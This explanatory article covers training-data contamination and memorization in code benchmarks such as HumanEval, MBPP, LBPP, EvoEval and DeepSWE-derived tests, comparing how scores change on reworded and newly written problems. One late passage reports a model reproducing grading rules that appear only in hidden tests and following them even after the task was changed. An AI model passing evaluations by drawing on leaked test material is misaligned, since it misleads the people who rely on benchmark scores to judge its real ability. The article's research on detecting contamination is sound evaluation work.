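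Models are less likely to forget contaminated fine-tuning data such as Code-Feedback, because developers use it near the end of training. They can also retain contaminated data from earlier stages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could still write out HumanEval problems with their gold solutions.

Rewording a test doesn't always remove the advantage of having trained on it. For *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) created 2,048 SQL and Python tasks in which a model picks one of four values to complete a program. Nothing in a task reveals which value is correct. One copy of each model trained on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the other half, so every task was tested with and without exposure. Training repeated each record 32 times. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25%, and by nearly as much on paraphrased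 tasks. A model had to remember only one value per task, which is easier to carry over to new wording than a full solution. The size of the gain is also a poor guide to the effect on HumanEval, where a capable model can work out the answer without having seen it.

### Practice on the same tasks

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem, even though the model's developers had filtered the data. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains another program that does this. They estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem.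 With duplicates this common, most are probably ordinary programming exercises that were not derived from MBPP.

They tested how such a rate affects scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they found no duplicates in Olmo's data. They put four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR problems into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the set, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those problems than models trained on clean data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR problems that had no duplicates in the set. Removing every leaked problem from a benchmark would therefore not remove all the benefit of the leak. However, the duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which is a large share overall.

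Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of MBPP (210 problems) and used HumanEval as a comparison, where they expected little change.

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, half used for training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mostly with the copied problems and, if anything, lowered the HumanEval score. Semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves of MBPP and raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, or 19 problems. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. A few MBPP tasks may also resemble HumanEval problems. Still, the model gained more on HumanEval from training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems than the Llama model lost when Wang and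 colleagues removed the leaked examples from Code-Feedback.

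## What rewritten and newly written problems show

A model that relies on recall may fail a HumanEval problem after someone rewords it or changes a detail, because the new wording doesn't lead the model to produce the memorized program or because that program is no longer correct. But a lower score is evidence of recall only if the new version is about as hard as the original.

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) shows that a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. Researchers had models write test cases for programs from LeetCode, an interview-practice site. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on programs from after October 2023, when its training data ended. However, three models whose training data extended past all of the programs also did worse on the newer ones. The newer programs were harder, with execution paths averaging 289 statements, compared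 with 220 for the older ones.

A model that passes a rewritten problem may still be contaminated, since the benefit of a leaked copy can carry over to a paraphrase, as it did in *LeakScale*.

### HumanEval rewritten by GPT-4

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 turn HumanEval into seven new sets, called EvoEval, and tested 51 models on them. Five of the sets change the task and have 100 problems each. The table shows how each of these five changes one HumanEval problem, counting the vowels in a string. The last column shows how far the models' scores fell on average, as a percentage of their HumanEval scores.

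| Set | What GPT-4 changed | The vowel problem becomes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Added requirements or reasoning steps | Count vowels using a separate, custom vowel list | 58.7% |
| Creative | Wrote an unusual story around the ideas | Create an alias using vowels and consonants | 50.2% |
| Combine | Merged two problems | List the vowels in planets' names, in order of orbit | 78.1% |
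| Subtle | Made one small change | Count only lowercase vowels | 5.0% |
| Tool Use | Supplied helper functions for a larger task | Count how often each vowel occurs, given a function that recognizes vowels | 4.9% |

The other two sets, Verbose and Concise, reword all 164 descriptions and keep the tasks the same.

GPT-4 also wrote the solutions and tests for the new tasks. It first solved each problem it had drafted, and the researchers ran test inputs through that solution to get the expected outputs. GPT-4 used those outputs to correct the worked examples in the description, then solved the revised problem. If the two solutions gave different outputs, the description was probably ambiguous, so GPT-4 rewrote it and repeated the check. Xia and colleagues then examined every problem by hand and added more tests.

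Scores drop by an average of 39.4% across the five altered sets. At that rate, a model that solves 80% of HumanEval would solve about 48% of the altered problems. But Difficult, Creative and Combine account for 95% of the average drop. GPT-4 had made the problems in those three sets more complex, with descriptions 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as HumanEval's, so a programmer who had never seen HumanEval would probably also do worse on them.

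Without the helper functions, the Tool Use problems were harder for the models than HumanEval's, and the models solved only 28.6% of them on average. The drop on Tool Use was small because the helpers raised that score by 81%, which happened to bring it close to the HumanEval average.

Subtle is the best of the five for detecting recall, because its problems are about as hard as the originals. The 5.0% drop understates the effect because it is measured against all 164 originals, and the 100 that GPT-4 altered were easier than the rest. Compared with their scores on the original versions of those 100 problems, the models' scores fell by 24.0%. The two figures imply that the models scored about a quarter higher on those 100 originals than on the full benchmark.

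Xia and colleagues also report that scores on Subtle fell by 7.6% for instruction-tuned models and by less than 1% for base models, which they see as a possible sign that the instruction-tuned models had memorized the benchmark. This comparison again uses all 164 originals. If base models also score about a quarter higher on the 100 that GPT-4 altered, their real loss is about 21%, compared with 26% for instruction-tuned models. The small changes therefore probably lowered scores in both groups.

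We would expect a loss of that size if models often recall the original answer, but it could also come from common coding habits. Programmers usually ignore case when they count vowels, so a model that had learned only from ordinary code might do the same when told to count only lowercase ones. Running the failed programs on the original tests would show how often models had solved the old problem, but not whether they had learned the answer from HumanEval.

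GPT-4's role in writing the problems makes the rankings harder to interpret. The consistency check favors problems that GPT-4 can solve reliably, and GPT-4 had the smallest overall drop of the 51 models. GPT-4-Turbo narrowly beat GPT-4 on HumanEval but solved only 45 of the Combine problems, compared with GPT-4's 53. On Subtle, where GPT-4 had written little new text, GPT-4-Turbo led 82 to 76.

### Joining and splitting solved problems

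Another way to control for difficulty is to build new problems from ones that a model has already solved. GPT-4 had solved both source problems for 93 of the 100 Combine problems, but it solved only 50 of those 93 combinations. Some combinations need extra logic, so Xia and colleagues also built 1,074 simpler chains, in which the output of one HumanEval problem becomes the input of the next. One chain adds two numbers and then multiplies the odd digits of the result. GPT-4 had solved both parts of 1,018 chains, and it solved 75% of them when chained. GPT-4-Turbo solved only 47%.

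A model that had memorized two problems separately might well fail to solve a chain that joins their descriptions end to end. But the results suggest that this format also confused some models more than others. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved 62% of the chains whose parts it had solved, compared with 47% for GPT-4-Turbo, and programming ability is unlikely to explain that difference.

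The researchers also split each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones. GPT-4 solved 47 of the originals, but both halves of only 37 of those (79%). Xia and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing solutions they have seen without learning the ideas behind them, which could explain why a model solves a whole problem but fails on half of it. But ordinary mistakes would produce much the same result. GPT-4 solved 84 of the 94 halves, or 89%, and a model with that success rate would solve both halves of a pair about 80% of the time.

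### The same task in different words

Verbose and Concise avoid most of these issues because they keep the original tasks and tests. Instruction-tuned models lost 3.4% of their HumanEval scores on Verbose and 4.0% on Concise, while base models gained 0.5% and 2.1%. For an instruction-tuned model that solves 75% of HumanEval, this means solving four or five fewer problems.

Xia and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models have overfitted to HumanEval's exact descriptions. Leaks in fine-tuning data such as Code-Feedback could cause this, and would explain why base models' scores didn't fall. But instruction-tuned models may be sensitive to wording in general. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to reword problems absent from the models' training data and measure how much that alone lowers scores. Even if recall explains the whole loss, the loss is four or five problems,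 a small part of a high HumanEval score.

In *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, Bradbury and More (2024) reworded HumanEval problems by filling in templates. For example, one original problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. A template version replaces the numbers with measurements and the threshold with a minimum distance. They wrote five versions of each of ten randomly chosen problems to make HumanEval_T. Scores are the share of unit tests passed, so a partly correct program still earns credit.

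| Model | Original ten problems | Average of five versions | Lowest and highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 75.9% | 65.3%, 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 79.5% | 73.1%, 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5% | 86.2% | 72.2%, 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7% | 79.7% | 75.0%, 90.0% |

Three of the four models did better on the originals than on any of the five rewritten versions, which is what leakage would produce. The biggest drop was for Llama 3.1, which *LNE-Blocking* assumed had never trained on HumanEval.

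However, the sample has only ten problems, so a model that fails every test on one of them loses ten points. The five versions are supposed to be interchangeable, yet Claude's scores on them differ by as much as 24 points, twice its average drop from the originals. Each version also has its own handwritten tests, which may be stricter or more lenient than the original tests. Bradbury and More call the results "not conclusive".

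A larger study found little sign of recall on HumanEval. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 datasets. For code-generation problems, they used a language model to paraphrase each description five times, ordered the versions by their distance from the original, and looked for a sudden fall in performance:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(p_j - p_{j+1})$$

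Here p_j is the model's average performance on version j. The idea is that when the wording changes, performance drops abruptly if the model memorized the answer and gradually if it understands the task.

Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on most of the six code-generation sets, which include HumanEval. The clearest exception was StarCoder, at about 0.8 on APPS, which its developers had included in its training data. The method therefore detected known exposure in at least one case. All the models were also more sensitive on MBPP than on the other sets.

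These results are only weak evidence that HumanEval scores are free of recall. Djiré and colleagues measure performance by edit distance from a reference answer, so a correct program written differently can look like a failure. High sensitivity can also mean that a model never learned the skill properly. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that has seen a text many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it. The researchers raise this possibility for two other benchmarks, but it could easily apply to HumanEval because dozens of copies and several reworded versions are in circulation.

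### Problems written from scratch

Writing new problems avoids the doubt about whether a paraphrase is different enough from the original. Matton and colleagues had people with competitive programming experience write 161 new problems, called Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). The writers could take ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online but couldn't copy exercises from the web or from a language model. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals for being unoriginal, too easy or unclear.

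Lower scores on LBPP are weak evidence of contamination, because its writers had to find problems that a strong model at Cohere could not solve. Of the mistakes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R Refresh shared, 21% involved two- or three-dimensional arrays and 18% involved graph algorithms. One problem that no model solved requires a simulation to find the median number of cards a player must draw to reach a given total.

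Changes in rank are more informative, since every model faces the same harder problems. The table shows seven of the 28 models tested.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1st → 5th |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2nd → 2nd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3rd → 1st |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 5th → 9th |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 49% | 6th → 6th |
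| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% | 7th → 4th |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8th → 14th |

Mistral Large scored two points above GPT-4o on HumanEval, a lead of about three problems, but 13 points below it on LBPP. It did about as well on LBPP as Llama 3 70B, which had scored ten points lower on HumanEval. Near 50%, an LBPP score has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain why Mistral Large placed just behind GPT-4, but it is less likely to explain the gap to GPT-4o. Leakage or overfitting may have raised Mistral Large's HumanEval score, though the model may also just be better at short functions than at arrays and graphs.

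Large changes like this were uncommon. Twenty of the 28 models moved by two places or fewer, and the published ranks have a correlation of 0.95. HumanEval was therefore still a good guide to which models were stronger in 2024, but it was unreliable for comparing models with similar scores.

LBPP also shows that much of the progress on HumanEval was real. Matton and colleagues released the new problems in July 2024, after developers had trained the models in the next table.

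| Older and newer model | HumanEval | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | 75% → 90% | 37% → 63% |
| Claude 2 → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% → 88% | 34% → 64% |
| Largest Llama 2 chat model → Llama 3 70B | 32% → 82% | 10% → 49% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gained more percentage points on the unseen problems in LBPP than on HumanEval, where the newer models had little room left to improve. Meta's models gained less on LBPP than on HumanEval (39 points instead of 50), but the gain was still large. Memorized HumanEval solutions would not produce gains like these on LBPP.

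### Current models on unfamiliar work

Researchers now test the best models on whole software projects, where contamination is also a problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped this widely used software engineering benchmark because of leaked tasks and faulty tests.

DeepSWE, one of the newer replacements, has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits accidental leakage. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match. A typical change is to require lowercase filenames.

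*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper concludes that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, and a comparison with models known never to have trained on DeepSWE would help to separate the two explanations. Most of the models' ability carried over, since both still solved more than four-fifths as many of the altered tasks as of the originals.

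There is separate evidence that Kimi was exposed to another benchmark. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 included in its output grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the task was to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, with no limits on the vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Leaked material could therefore explain part of Kimi's drop on MaxxBench, but DeepSeek's model dropped by almost as much, and Qin and colleagues offer no comparable evidence that it was exposed.

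Newly released tasks give a better idea of what current models can do without recall. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced coding tasks scored on whether a change would be good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%.

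The lower scores are unsurprising, because the new reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The uneven drops could mean that some models had overfitted to the old version, but harder tasks also tend to separate models whose scores were close. Cognition takes its tasks from existing code repositories, so the models may have trained on some of the surrounding code.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids that problem by using private code licensed from companies, so models could not have copied the solutions from the public internet. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems, often with changes to several services at once. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, at 38.8%, but this is a rough estimate because there were only ten tasks.
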